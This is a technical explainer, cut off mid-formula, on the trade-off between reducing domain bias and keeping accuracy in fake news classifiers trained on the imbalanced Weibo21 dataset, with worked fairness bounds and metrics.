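# The trade-off between removing domain bias and keeping accuracy in classifiers trained on imbalanced multi-domain data

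## How imbalanced domains make a classifier err unevenly, and how this is measured

Multi-domain classification means training one classifier on items from several sources or subject areas, called domains. For example, a news platform might use one detector to flag fake stories in finance, health and disaster news. Such a detector tends to make different mistakes in different domains. It may flag too many true stories in one and miss too many fake ones in another. Researchers call these systematic differences domain bias, and debiasing is any change to the data, training or outputs intended to reduce them. Debiasing often lowers accuracy. Researchers have studied the same trade-off for longer in work on fairness between demographic groups, which is where most of the vocabulary comes from.

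Weibo21, released with *MDFEND* by Nan, Cao and colleagues (2021), is a standard public dataset for studying this problem in fake news detection. It contains 9,128 posts from the Chinese platform Sina Weibo, dated between December 2014 and March 2021. Weibo's own moderators had officially judged 4,488 of the posts to be misinformation, and NewsVerify, a service that checks suspicious Weibo posts, had verified the other 4,640 as real. Ten experts then sorted every post into one of nine domains. If they disagreed too much about a post in the first round, they discussed it until they agreed. *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Model for Fake News Detection* (2026) still uses the dataset to evaluate a new detector.

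### Two separate imbalances

Over the whole of Weibo21 the two classes look balanced, with 49% of the posts fake. The single domains look quite different.

| Domain | Real | Fake | Share of all posts | Label rate (share fake) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 143 | 93 | 2.6% | 39.4% |
| Military | 121 | 222 | 3.8% | 64.7% |
| Education | 243 | 248 | 5.3% | 50.5% |
| Disaster | 185 | 591 | 8.5% | 76.1% |
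| Politics | 306 | 546 | 9.3% | 64.0% |
| Health | 485 | 515 | 11.0% | 51.5% |
| Finance | 959 | 362 | 14.5% | 27.4% |
| Entertainment | 1,000 | 440 | 15.8% | 30.5% |
| Society | 1,198 | 1,471 | 29.2% | 55.1% |

The domains differ in size, with about eleven times as many posts in Society as in Science, and in the share of posts labelled fake, which runs from 27.4% in Finance to 76.1% in Disaster. *Where Detectors Fail* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) correlated the two across the nine domains, using a slightly smaller version of the dataset, and found r = −0.179, which is hard to distinguish from zero with only nine points. Correcting one imbalance therefore does not correct the other. For example, copying Science posts until the domain was as big as Society would still leave it 39.4% fake.

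The label rates also depend on how Nan and colleagues gathered the posts. Their fake items had reached Weibo's moderators, and their real items had come to the attention of a checking service, so the 76.1% figure does not estimate how much disaster news on Weibo is false. A detector that learns this rate in training may apply it where it does not hold.

### From label rate to habit

Ordinary training adjusts a network to reduce its total loss over all training items. Nan and colleagues use binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for two classes. If the network assigns a post a probability p of being fake, the loss is −log p when the post is fake and −log(1 − p) when it is real. The formula has no term for the domain, but the domain affects p through the post's text.

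A post's wording often reveals its domain. In Weibo21, "navy" and "army" are among the most common words in military news, and "students" and "university" are among the most common in education news. Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Guided Multi-View Multi-Domain Fake News Detection*, found that writing style and emotional tone also vary by domain. The text is an imperfect signal, though. When they trained networks to predict the domain from it, many posts overlapped, especially those in Society. But several detectors do not have to infer the domain, because they take its label as an input.

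Among 100 Disaster posts whose wording doesn't indicate whether they are true, about 76 are fake. The network cannot tell them apart, so it assigns them all the same probability p of being fake. Their total loss is −76 log p − 24 log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.76. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the detector labels all 100 posts fake, including the 24 real ones. For 100 equally uninformative Finance posts, the loss is smallest at about p = 0.27, so the detector labels them all real and misses 27 fakes.

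Most posts do offer some clue, and for these the label rate acts as a handicap. By Bayes' rule,

odds that a post is fake = (fake posts ÷ real posts in its domain) × (likelihood of the text among the domain's fake posts ÷ likelihood among its real posts).

The first factor is 591/185, or about 3.2, in Disaster, and 362/959, or about 0.38, in Finance. So a Disaster post avoids the fake label only if its text is more than 3.2 times likelier among real posts than among fake ones, while a Finance post receives the label only if its text is more than 2.6 times likelier among fake posts than among real ones. This difference affects almost entirely posts whose text is ambiguous. On data with these label rates, this rule also labels the most posts correctly, so equalizing the errors across domains can reduce accuracy.

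The same thing happens with single words. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, studied a classifier for toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic training comments but in only 0.5% of comments overall, and the classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". They attribute this to the training data having too few harmless uses of the word to correct the classifier for treating the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

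The number of posts in a domain also matters, because every post counts equally in the loss. A change to the network that helps Society a little can therefore lower the total loss even if it hurts Science a lot. Feng and colleagues argue that data-rich domains dominate training in this way and leave the small ones poorly fitted. Their measurements suggest that size is not the only factor. MMDFND, a detector that reads both text and images, reached 75.00% accuracy in Science but 97.37% in Military, the second-smallest domain.

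### The pattern in four detectors

If the account of label rates is right, detectors should raise too many false alarms in mostly fake domains and miss too many fakes in mostly real ones. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real items that a detector classifies as fake, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of fake items that it classifies as real. In *Dual-Teacher De-biasing Distillation Framework for Multi-domain Fake News Detection*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2023) measured both rates for four detectors published between 2018 and 2022. They used the four domains they considered most imbalanced, two with high label rates and two with the lowest.

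| Detector | Disaster FPR / FNR | Politics FPR / FNR | Finance FPR / FNR | Entertainment FPR / FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EANN | 17.6% / 7.4% | 21.2% / 4.2% | 9.4% / 16.4% | 7.4% / 13.1% |
| EDDFN | 26.7% / 6.6% | 19.2% / 12.6% | 7.3% / 19.2% | 7.4% / 14.3% |
| MDFEND | 14.7% / 5.7% | 17.1% / 5.9% | 5.7% / 13.7% | 4.4% / 14.3% |
| M3FEND | 20.6% / 4.1% | 23.1% / 4.2% | 5.7% / 13.7% | 2.5% / 14.3% |

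The prediction holds in all sixteen cells. Every detector has a higher FPR than FNR in Disaster and Politics, and a higher FNR than FPR in Finance and Entertainment, even though their designs differ a good deal. MDFEND combines several expert networks and weights them by domain, M3FEND adds a memory of what each domain's news looks like, and EDDFN keeps domain-specific and shared features apart. Even EANN, which uses domain-adversarial training to remove domain information from its features, shows this pattern. Li and colleagues point out that when a platform marks a true disaster warning as fake, it may delay people's response to a real danger.

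General-purpose language models also perform unevenly across topics, as networks trained on data like Weibo21 do. *Many Ways to Be Fake* (2026) tested GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash and found both more accurate on news about AI and technology and significantly less accurate on news about COVID-19 and public health. It suggests that uneven coverage in the models' pretraining text is the likely cause. The paper reports these results as accuracy by topic, so they cannot show whether the errors are mostly false alarms or mostly misses.

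### Accuracy, F1 and two standards of equal treatment

Average accuracy is the share of all test items that a classifier gets right. Large domains dominate it, and it can hide wide differences between domains. MMDFND, for example, averages 88.65% but scores 75.00% in Science and 97.37% in Military. Worst-domain accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any domain, reveals such a weakness but not a difference in the kind of error. Weighting M3FEND's error rates by the label rates gives an accuracy of about 92% in both Disaster and Finance, yet the detector flags one real post in five in Disaster and one in seventeen in Finance.

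Much of the fake news literature reports F1 instead of accuracy. Precision is the share of items called fake that really are fake, and recall is the share of fake items that the detector catches, or 1 − FNR. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

This score runs from 0 to 1. Nan and colleagues used it to show why researchers pool domains for training. A classifier built on the language model BERT scored 0.91 in Military after training on all nine domains, against 0.78 after training on Military alone. Pooling does not always help, and in Health a simpler network's score dropped from 0.91 to 0.88.

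F1 can mislead in comparisons between domains because precision depends on the share of items labelled fake. A detector with an FPR and an FNR of 10% in both domains would have an F1 of 0.93 in Disaster and 0.83 in Finance. Macro F1, which Zhu and colleagues report, is the average of the F1 for the fake class and the F1 for the real class. It largely removes the discrepancy in this example, with values of 0.87 in Disaster and 0.88 in Finance.

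Fairness research offers two main standards for equal treatment. Demographic parity requires positive predictions to be equally frequent in every group, which here means that the detector labels the same share of posts as fake in every domain. Equalized odds requires FPR and FNR to be the same in every domain. When domains have different shares of fake posts, a detector can satisfy one standard and violate the other. A flawless detector would label 76.1% of Disaster posts and 27.4% of Finance posts as fake. This violates demographic parity by almost 49 percentage points but satisfies equalized odds, because both error rates are zero in every domain.

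### Total disparity

Real classifiers never meet equalized odds exactly, so researchers need a measure of the distance from it. The usual one for domain bias goes back to Dixon and colleagues, who devised it for identity terms such as "gay" or "muslim". It has two parts, the false positive equality difference (FPED) and the false negative equality difference (FNED):

FPED = Σ |FPR − FPR_d|

FNED = Σ |FNR − FNR_d|

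Total disparity = FPED + FNED

Each sum runs over the domains d. FPR and FNR without a subscript are the rates over all test items, and a lower total means the error rates are more even across domains.

Suppose a test set has three domains with 220, 100 and 100 real items, and a detector wrongly flags 11, 10 and 21 of them. The FPRs are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.21, and the overall FPR is 42 errors in 420 items, or 0.10. The domains differ from the overall rate by 0.05, 0 and 0.11, so FPED is 0.16. If the FNRs are 0.15, 0.10 and 0.04 and the overall FNR is 0.10, FNED is 0.05 + 0 + 0.06 = 0.11. Adding the two gives a Total disparity of 0.27.

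The measure can improve because errors rise in one domain, not only because they fall in another. Suppose the detector gets worse in the first domain and wrongly flags 22 real items there instead of 11. The overall FPR rises to 0.126, but FPED improves from 0.16 to 0.136, even though no domain is better off. Fairness researchers call this levelling down, and it is a reason to read Total disparity alongside the error rates.

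Because the measure is a sum, it also grows with the number of domains. Li and colleagues report a Total disparity for M3FEND of 1.0966 on the nine domains of Weibo21 and 0.5869 on an English dataset with three. The English total is about half as large, but dividing each total by its number of domains reverses the order, giving 0.12 for Weibo21 and 0.20 for the English dataset. *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* (Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah, 2021) criticizes FPED and FNED because, without normalization, their scores can be misleadingly high and can't be compared across different numbers of groups. It recommends publishing the results for each group whenever possible.

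Rankings of detectors within one small domain are unreliable because the test set contains few posts from that domain. Zhu and colleagues put a fifth of the data into the test set and keep the domain proportions, which leaves about 19 fake Science posts. One misclassified post changes the Science FNR by about five points and can change Total disparity by about 0.05. The Disaster FPRs in the table above are consistent with a test set of about 34 real Disaster posts, so each error changes the FPR by 2.9 points, and the gap between MDFEND and M3FEND amounts to two posts.

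The evidence for a difference between domains is stronger. M3FEND's rates correspond to 7 errors on 34 real posts in Disaster and 5 on 204 in Entertainment. The 95% confidence intervals, about 10% to 37% and about 1% to 6%, do not overlap.

Because FPED sums absolute differences, chance errors do not cancel out. A domain whose measured rate is too high by chance adds to the sum, and so does one whose rate is too low. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) proved in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that the mean absolute deviation between groups, a measure similar to FPED, overstates the true disparity on average. In their simulations, every summary measure they examined also overstated the disparity, most of all when some groups were small.

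The effect is large for Weibo21. A hypothetical detector with a true FPR and FNR of 8% in every domain would have no domain bias, but on a test set with a fifth of the posts, sampling noise alone would give it an expected Total disparity of about 0.46. M3FEND's 1.0966 is far above that level. But when a method lowers the score to 0.7 or 0.5, it becomes harder to tell a slightly uneven detector from an even one.

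A builder who penalizes gaps that are only noise loses accuracy. Lum and colleagues warn of this, and *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) calls it fairness overfitting. To correct for noise, Lum and colleagues measure the variance between groups and subtract the average sampling variance. On a common income dataset, a disparity in true positive rates that had looked statistically certain could not be distinguished from zero after this correction. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* puts a confidence interval around each group's gap and counts only the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval. But small groups have wide intervals, so this approach can miss real harms. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) notes that ignoring estimation error leads to missed harms as well as false alarms. The fake news studies mostly report the uncorrected sum of the gaps.

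### Where debiasing can act

Developers can reduce domain bias by changing the data, the training or the outputs. Before training, they can collect more posts for a domain that has few, or add real items to a domain where nearly everything is fake. Dixon and colleagues similarly added harmless text containing identity terms, taken from Wikipedia articles. During training, developers can change what the network optimizes, for example by penalizing gaps between domains, weighting items differently, or adding an adversary that tries to recover the domain from the features. After training, they can move the classifier's cut-off separately in each domain, say from 0.5 to 0.7 for Disaster, so that fewer real posts are labelled fake. Moving the cut-off takes the least computation because it needs no retraining, but it cannot repair features that separate real from fake poorly.

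## Why equal treatment of domains can cost accuracy in theory

Moving the cut-off is also the simplest way to see how much equal treatment lowers accuracy, because the rest of the detector stays the same. Suppose a detector gives each post a score, x, for the evidence that it is fake. The scores are normally distributed with variance 1, and their mean is +1 for fake posts and −1 for real posts. If these distributions are the same in every domain, the detector separates fake from real posts equally well in Disaster and Finance, and the two domains differ only in their share of fake posts, which is 76.1% in Disaster and 27.4% in Finance.

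### Two thresholds or one

By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that a post is fake are 2x + log(fake ÷ real), where "fake" and "real" are the numbers of fake and real posts in its domain. The detector makes the fewest errors if it flags every post that is at least as likely to be fake as real. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026) build their analysis on this standard rule in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*. Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, express it as a threshold on the log-likelihood ratio, which here is 2x and must reach log(real ÷ fake). The best threshold for x is therefore half of log(real ÷ fake), which is −0.58 in Disaster and 0.49 in Finance.

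| Thresholds | Domain | Threshold for x | FPR | FNR | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for each domain | Disaster | −0.58 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 12.4% |
| Best for each domain | Finance | 0.49 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 13.3% |
| One for both | Disaster | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 15.9% |
| One for both | Finance | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 15.9% |

With separate thresholds, the imaginary detector shows the same pattern that Li and colleagues measured in four real detectors, with many false alarms in Disaster and many misses in Finance. It has enough training data and fits every domain well, but the thresholds that minimize its total errors produce different rates of false alarms and misses in each domain.

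Setting both thresholds to zero reduces Total disparity across the two domains from 0.52 to zero. If each domain has as many posts as in Weibo21, raising the Disaster threshold means the detector stops flagging about 33 real posts but misses about 60 more fakes. Lowering the Finance threshold means it catches about 53 more fakes but flags about 86 more real posts. Together, the changes add about 61 errors on 2,097 posts, which raises the error rate by 2.9 percentage points. Every Disaster post whose label changes is more likely fake than real, given its evidence and domain, but the detector now labels it real.

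Any other common threshold would also equalize the error rates, because the evidence has the same distributions in both domains. For these two domains, a common threshold of 0.09 gives the lowest overall error, but it lowers that error only from 15.9% to 15.8%. The error is then 17.1% in Disaster and 15.0% in Finance.

Whether the single threshold lowers accuracy depends on the mix of fake and real posts in the test set. If the two were equally common in both domains, log(real ÷ fake) would be zero, and a threshold at zero would be most accurate. The separate thresholds from the table would then misclassify 19.7% of Disaster posts and 18.6% of Finance posts. Replacing them with the single threshold therefore lowers accuracy by about three points on the imbalanced test set and raises it by about three on the balanced one.

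A range of compromises lies between the two settings. Sharma and colleagues show that, for a given tolerated gap between two groups, the most accurate classifier still compares each item's probability with a threshold, but shifts that threshold from one half by an amount that depends on the group. They use this to estimate the Pareto frontier from the probabilities and group labels alone. A debiasing method that falls short of the frontier loses some accuracy for reasons other than the fairness requirement, such as poor training.

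### The price of demographic parity

Sharma and colleagues also give the formula for the most accurate way to flag the same share of posts in both domains, as demographic parity requires. The probability threshold rises in the domain where a larger share was flagged and falls in the other, and it moves further in the smaller domain. In the example, the thresholds for x become 1.03 in Disaster and −0.12 in Finance. The detector then flags 37.6% of the posts in each domain and misses about half of the Disaster fakes. Its error is 39.6% in Disaster, 17.4% in Finance and 25.6% overall, compared with 13.0% overall for the best separate thresholds.

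Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that for any classifier that satisfies demographic parity, the error rates in two groups add up to at least the gap between the groups' label rates. This lower bound holds for every set of features, so better features can reduce the error only up to a point.

The proof takes two steps. Let r be the share of fake posts in a domain and q the share that the detector flags. False alarms push q above r, and misses push it below, so q − r equals the share of posts that are false alarms minus the share that are misses. The size of this difference cannot exceed the sum of the two shares, which is the domain's error rate:

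|q − r| ≤ error.

Under demographic parity, q is the same in Disaster and Finance. Applying the inequality to both domains gives

error in Disaster + error in Finance ≥ |r_Disaster − q| + |q − r_Finance| ≥ |r_Disaster − r_Finance|.

Finally, by the triangle inequality, the distances from q to the two label rates add up to at least the gap between those rates. For these two domains the gap is 0.487, so at least one has an error rate of 24% or more.

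Out of 100 posts from each domain, about 76 are fake in Disaster and 27 in Finance. A detector that must flag the same number of posts in each domain will therefore make at least 49 errors, even if it is given every correct label. If it flags 50 in each, it misses 26 Disaster fakes and flags 23 real Finance posts. Flagging 76 in each would put all 49 errors in Finance, and flagging 27 would put them all in Disaster.

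The inequality also bounds accuracy on the whole of Weibo21. Forced errors are fewest when the common share is 55.1%, the label rate of Society, the largest domain. Even then, a detector must misclassify about 1,088 of the 9,128 posts, mostly in Finance, Entertainment and Disaster, so its accuracy under demographic parity cannot exceed 88.1%. MMDFND, which does not have to satisfy demographic parity, averages 88.65%.

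Real methods usually reach demographic parity only approximately, which weakens the bound. Zhao and Gordon show that the two error rates must add up to at least the gap in label rates minus the gap in flagged shares. If a detector flags 20 percentage points more posts in Disaster than in Finance, this minimum falls from 0.487 to 0.287. It reaches zero when the flagged shares differ as much as the label rates do, as they would with a perfect detector.

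A similar bound applies to the features inside a network. A classifier's output cannot distinguish two domains better than the features it is computed from, so the formula can use the difference between the feature distributions, measured as the largest gap in the probability of any event, in place of the gap in flagged shares. As training makes the features more alike across domains, the guaranteed minimum error rises. The actual error may lie well above this minimum. On census income data, where label rates for men and women differ by 0.197, Zhao and Gordon's most strongly debiased network had a gap of 0.028 in positive predictions. Under the bound, its error rates for the two groups had to add up to at least 0.169, and they added up to 0.360.

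### Why the sizes of the domains matter

The sum of two error rates counts both domains equally, but average accuracy gives more weight to the larger one. Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, derived a bound that takes the proportions into account. It concerns cross-entropy, the training loss that Nan and colleagues also use, for features with the same distribution in both groups:

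minimum cross-entropy = gap in label rates × H(domain).

H(domain) is the entropy of the domain label, a measure of how hard it is to guess which domain a random post comes from. The formula assumes that a post's text fully determines both its label and its domain. If it does not, the product is added to the uncertainty that the text leaves anyway.

The 100 posts from each domain help to explain the product. For the features to have the same distribution in both domains, each feature value must occur equally often in each. The best arrangement gives 27 Disaster fakes the same features as the 27 Finance fakes, and the 24 real Disaster posts the same features as 24 real Finance posts. The remaining 49 Disaster fakes must then share their features with the remaining 49 real Finance posts. Among these posts, the label depends entirely on the domain, which can't be inferred from the features,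 so a classifier is exactly as uncertain about the label as about the domain. The share of posts affected equals the gap in label rates.

Weibo21 has 776 Disaster posts and 1,321 Finance posts, so the domain entropy is 0.66 nats and the minimum cross-entropy is 0.32 nats. The entropy of these posts' real-or-fake labels is 0.69 nats. Features that contain no information about the domain must therefore lose at least 47% of the information about which posts are fake.

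Entropy is highest when the domains are equally large, so balancing their sizes raises the minimum overall error. This happens because a classifier makes the fewest errors on the ambiguous posts by using the larger domain's labels, which puts all the errors in the smaller domain. Using Finance's labels gives an error rate of 48.7% in Disaster and, at best, none in Finance, or 18.0% overall. If a developer copied Disaster posts until the domains were equally large, the minimum overall error would rise to 24.4%. A low overall error can also hide a very high error rate in a small domain. With 99 Finance posts for every Disaster post, the minimum overall error would fall to 0.5%, but the error rate in Disaster would still be 48.7%.

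### What invariant features guarantee

Some methods used in fake news detection indirectly promote demographic parity, though their developers may never have intended it. If domain-adversarial training removes all domain information, the features have the same distribution in every domain, a condition known as marginal invariance. In *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) set out the consequences of this condition in a series of propositions that connect earlier results.

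Marginal invariance implies demographic parity if neither the classifier nor its threshold uses the domain label. When the features have the same distribution in every domain, any score computed from them alone does too, so the same share of posts passes a fixed threshold in each domain. A detector that feeds the domain label into its final layers can still flag different shares in different domains, even if adversarial training has made the feature distributions identical. When demographic parity does hold and label rates differ between domains, Zhao and Gordon's bound applies, and the classifier must make errors in at least one domain.

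An adversary's success is therefore a poor measure of domain bias. Suppose the detector's only feature is a verdict, fake or real, that is always correct. An adversary that guesses Disaster for every fake post and Finance for every real one is right for 74% of the posts in these two domains, compared with 63% if it always guesses Finance. The feature reveals something about the domain because fakes are more common in Disaster, even though the detector makes no errors. Training that lowers the adversary's accuracy to 63% must make the verdict less accurate. As Parikh and colleagues argue, the ability to recover a group from the features does not by itself explain unfairness or differences in performance.

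Class-conditional invariance requires only that fake posts have the same feature distribution in every domain, and likewise for real posts. The proportions of fake and real posts may differ between domains. Applied to each class separately, the earlier reasoning shows that this implies equalized odds, meaning that the classifier flags the same share of real posts in every domain and misses the same share of fake ones. The evidence x in the worked example satisfies class-conditional invariance, which is why any threshold shared by all domains equalized the error rates.

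The two kinds of invariance conflict when label rates differ. In any domain,

share flagged = FPR + label rate × (1 − FNR − FPR).

If two domains have the same FPR and FNR but different label rates, their flagged shares can be equal only if 1 − FNR − FPR = 0. The detector then flags fake and real posts at the same rate, which makes it useless. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) generalizes this result to features, proving that they carry no information about the label if they satisfy both kinds of invariance and label rates differ between domains.

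Partial invariance leaves room for a trade-off, and its terms depend on the gap in label rates. For a yes-or-no decision, Matsui Smola and Smola measure the predictive signal in a group as the size of 1 − FNR − FPR. They prove that it cannot exceed

(gap in flagged shares + larger of the gaps in FPR and FNR) ÷ gap in label rates.

A detector with an FPR of 5% and an FNR of 10% in Disaster has a signal of 0.85, so its two kinds of unevenness between Disaster and Finance must add up to at least 0.41. A developer can choose where to allow this unevenness but cannot avoid it without weakening the detector. If the error rates are already equal, the developer can narrow the gap in flagged shares by giving a random selection of posts the same verdict regardless of their content. This does little to help anyone, but Matsui Smola and Smola use the construction to show that the limit is attainable.

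They also derive a minimum error rate for this case. If a detector has equal error rates in Disaster and Finance, and a developer halves the flagged-share gap from 0.487, the detector must misclassify at least 23% of the posts in the two domains. Meeting both standards therefore requires far more errors than equalized odds alone, which a perfect detector satisfies.

Label rates can also change after training. Parikh and colleagues prove that class-conditional invariance still holds after such a change, while marginal invariance generally does not. If fake and real posts each keep their feature distributions, changing the mix of the two changes the overall feature distribution but not the error rates. Suppose the share of fakes in Disaster drops to 30%. The single threshold at zero still has an FPR and an FNR of 15.9%. The thresholds that had achieved demographic parity now flag about 16%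 of Disaster posts but still flag 37.6% of Finance posts.

This difference matters for Weibo21 because its label rates may not match those on the platform. However, the proposition assumes that only the mix changes. New disasters bring new subjects and kinds of rumour, so the features of fake Disaster posts may also shift. If they do, neither kind of invariance is safe to rely on.

Neither kind guarantees calibrated scores. A calibrated score of 0.8 means that 80% of the posts with that score are fake, in every domain. In the worked example, a post with x = 0 has a 76.1% chance of being fake if it comes from Disaster and a 27.4% chance if it comes from Finance, so a score based on x alone cannot be right in both. Anyone who reads the detector's output as a probability would need to know the domain.

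One possible benefit of marginal invariance is that it can help bring two groups' total error rates closer together, if labels are clean and the same features warrant the same label in every domain. Zhao and Gordon prove that the difference between these error rates cannot exceed the sum of three quantities: the noise in the labels, the distance between the groups' feature distributions, and the disagreement between the best decision rules for the two groups. Removing domain information reduces the second quantity. But even when the total error rates are similar, the classifier can make opposite mistakes in the two groups, as it does under the separate thresholds in the worked example.

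### Why equalized odds can still cost accuracy

Equalized odds, unlike demographic parity, allows a perfect detector when label rates differ between groups. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, show that this also holds for features. Under class-conditional invariance, the flagged shares of two groups may differ by as much as their label rates do, and the lower bound on their combined error disappears. They also show that under equalized odds no group's error rate can exceed FPR + FNR, so a detector that keeps this sum low is accurate in every domain.

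Their training method minimizes FPR + FNR, which they call the balanced error rate, instead of the ordinary error. This gives fake and real items equal importance however many there are of each, as the threshold at zero does in the worked example. They report better results than earlier methods on balanced data. On an imbalanced dataset, their method was the only one to equalize the groups' error rates, but it lost accuracy, as one would expect from the example.

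An imperfect detector loses accuracy under equalized odds because it can make less use of the label rate to classify ambiguous posts. Better evidence reduces this loss because it leaves fewer ambiguous posts. If the means of x were +2 and −2 instead of +1 and −1, the best separate thresholds would give errors of 1.9% in Disaster and 2.0% in Finance, and a threshold at zero would give 2.3% in both. The overall loss of accuracy would fall from 2.9 percentage points to 0.3. Under demographic parity, the overall error could not fall below 18.0%, however good the evidence.

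Even when label rates are equal, equalized odds can reduce accuracy if the evidence is weaker in one domain. Suppose half the posts are fake in both Disaster and Science, but the means of x in Science are only +0.5 and −0.5. With a threshold at zero, the false positive and false negative rates are both 15.9% in Disaster and 30.9% in Science. No threshold brings both rates in Science down to 15.9%. The most accurate way to satisfy equalized odds is to raise Disaster's error rates to match Science's, for instance by reversing a random 22% of the predictions on Disaster posts. This is purely levelling down, since accuracy in Science does not improve.

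Matsui Smola and Smola found a milder version of this in three datasets on income and reoffending. In each of ten random splits of each dataset, making error rates exactly equal did not reduce the predictive signal for the group that was harder to predict. The loss fell on the group that was easier to predict. Multi-domain detectors are likely to have the same problem, since MMDFND is much less accurate in Science than in Military.

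Making features class-conditionally invariant can reduce accuracy further. Parikh and colleagues consider a disease that is mostly mild in one group and mostly severe in another. If the features of sick patients must have the same distribution in both groups, some mild cases in one group must receive the same features as severe cases in the other. Similarly, if fake Disaster news mostly uses recycled photographs and fake Finance news mostly uses invented figures, a network that aligns their features may have to discard the differences that make each kind recognizable. Parikh and colleagues also observed levelling down in their experiments with class-conditional invariance.

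### Measuring accuracy on an ideal distribution

All these losses in accuracy depend on the data used to measure them. Dutta and colleagues argue that if the data are biased, the loss may be due more to the data than to the fair classifier. In their model, recorded features are noisy measurements of traits that nobody can observe directly, such as ability. If the noise is greater for a disadvantaged group, that group's positive and negative cases are harder to separate in the recorded data. The most accurate classifier for each group then has a different false negative rate, so equalizing the rates means using a less accurate classifier for at least one group.

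Their numerical example uses exam scores with a variance of 1. In the advantaged group, unqualified candidates average 0 and qualified candidates average 4. In the disadvantaged group, the averages are 1 and 4. If half the candidates in each group are qualified, the best pass mark is 2 for the advantaged group, where the FPR and FNR are both 2.3%, and 2.5 for the disadvantaged group, where both are 6.7%. Using a pass mark of 2 for everyone equalizes the FNRs at 2.3%, but it raises the disadvantaged group's FPR to 15.9% and its total error from 6.7% to 9.1%.

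Now suppose that in an ideal dataset the disadvantaged group's unqualified candidates would also average 0. A pass mark of 2 is then best for that group too, with an error of 2.3%. The same classifier therefore loses accuracy on the recorded scores but not on the ideal ones. Dutta and colleagues prove that such ideal distributions exist whenever one group's classes are less separable than the other's. They conclude that researchers should judge accuracy against ideal data.

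The proof is sound, but it supports this conclusion only under several assumptions. The main analysis assumes that positive and negative cases are equally common in every group. This excludes the unequal label rates that cause the accuracy loss in the Disaster and Finance example, where the best detectors are uneven even though the evidence separates fake from real equally well in both domains. An appendix extends the analysis to unequal label rates and gives the threshold used above. For domain bias, an ideal dataset would need equal label rates across domains as well as evidence of equal quality.

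Whether that is reasonable depends on why label rates differ between domains. If Disaster looks mostly fake only because of how Nan and colleagues collected the posts, the mix of real and fake posts will be different when the detector is used, and the threshold at zero may be the more accurate one. If fakes really are that common among the disaster posts a platform checks, the 61 extra errors in the example are actual posts that the detector would misclassify, and calling another distribution ideal does not correct them.

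Dutta and colleagues also assume that the recorded labels are true and that no trade-off exists among the unobserved traits. Their argument does not cover the mistakes that moderators and fact-checkers make. It also assumes that the ideal world has no trade-off, so it cannot serve as evidence that the world is like that.

The ideal distribution is also not unique. The same part of the proof can be used to find distributions for which other thresholds, including unfair ones, are optimal. The existence of a distribution for which the fair threshold is optimal therefore does not show that the fair classifier is right. Dutta and colleagues narrow the choice by looking for the ideal distributions closest to the recorded data. *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (2025) similarly proposes finding a nearby distribution without a trade-off and steering the data towards it. A closer distribution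 is easier to reach, but its closeness is not evidence that it describes the posts a detector will be used on.

The case that fairness need not reduce accuracy is stronger when researchers know how the bias arose. *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* describes work by Blum and Stangl, who started with unbiased data and then removed cases from one group or corrupted their labels. Under certain conditions, the best fair classifier for the biased data was also the best classifier for the original data. However, they had set up the original data to have no trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

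*ABCFair* (2024) compared debiasing methods on a school-performance dataset that has both biased and unbiased labels, training the models on the biased ones. Fairer models were less accurate when measured against the biased labels but more accurate when measured against the unbiased labels. This supports the view in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) that fairness and accuracy can reinforce each other on unbiased data. However, the result comes from a single dataset, and a similar check isn't possible on Weibo21, which has no second set of labels. Researchers also disagree more generally about whether accuracy on recorded labels is the right measure.

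Dutta and colleagues also propose collecting more informative features for the group whose cases are harder to separate, a remedy that does not depend on choosing an ideal. They prove that a new feature improves separability if and only if it adds information about the label that the existing features lack. For a fake news detector, this could mean adding images or readers' comments in domains where the text is not very informative. *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) criticizes Dutta and colleagues for presenting data collection as a value-neutral solution. The statistical benefit is clear in Dutta and colleagues' exam example, where one extra test score for the disadvantaged group reduces the accuracy lost to equal FNRs but does not eliminate it.

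## What happens to accuracy when domain information is removed

When label rates differ between domains, a detector whose features contain no domain information cannot reduce its errors below a certain minimum. Real detectors seldom have such features, so this minimum alone is not enough to predict how much accuracy they lose. Researchers measure the loss by comparing the accuracy of the same detector trained with and without domain-adversarial training, a common method for removing domain information.

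### How domain-adversarial training works

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, build a network from three parts. A feature extractor turns each item into a list of numbers. A label classifier uses these numbers to predict the item's label (here, fake or real), and a domain classifier uses the same numbers to predict its domain. Each training step then runs as follows:

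1. The feature extractor processes a batch of items, and both classifiers make their predictions.
2. The training program computes a label loss and a domain loss from the mistakes.
3. It adjusts each classifier to reduce that classifier's own loss, so the domain classifier becomes better at recognizing domains.
4. It adjusts the feature extractor to reduce the label loss and to increase the domain loss.

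The last step changes each weight in the feature extractor by

−μ × (gradient of the label loss − λ × gradient of the domain loss),

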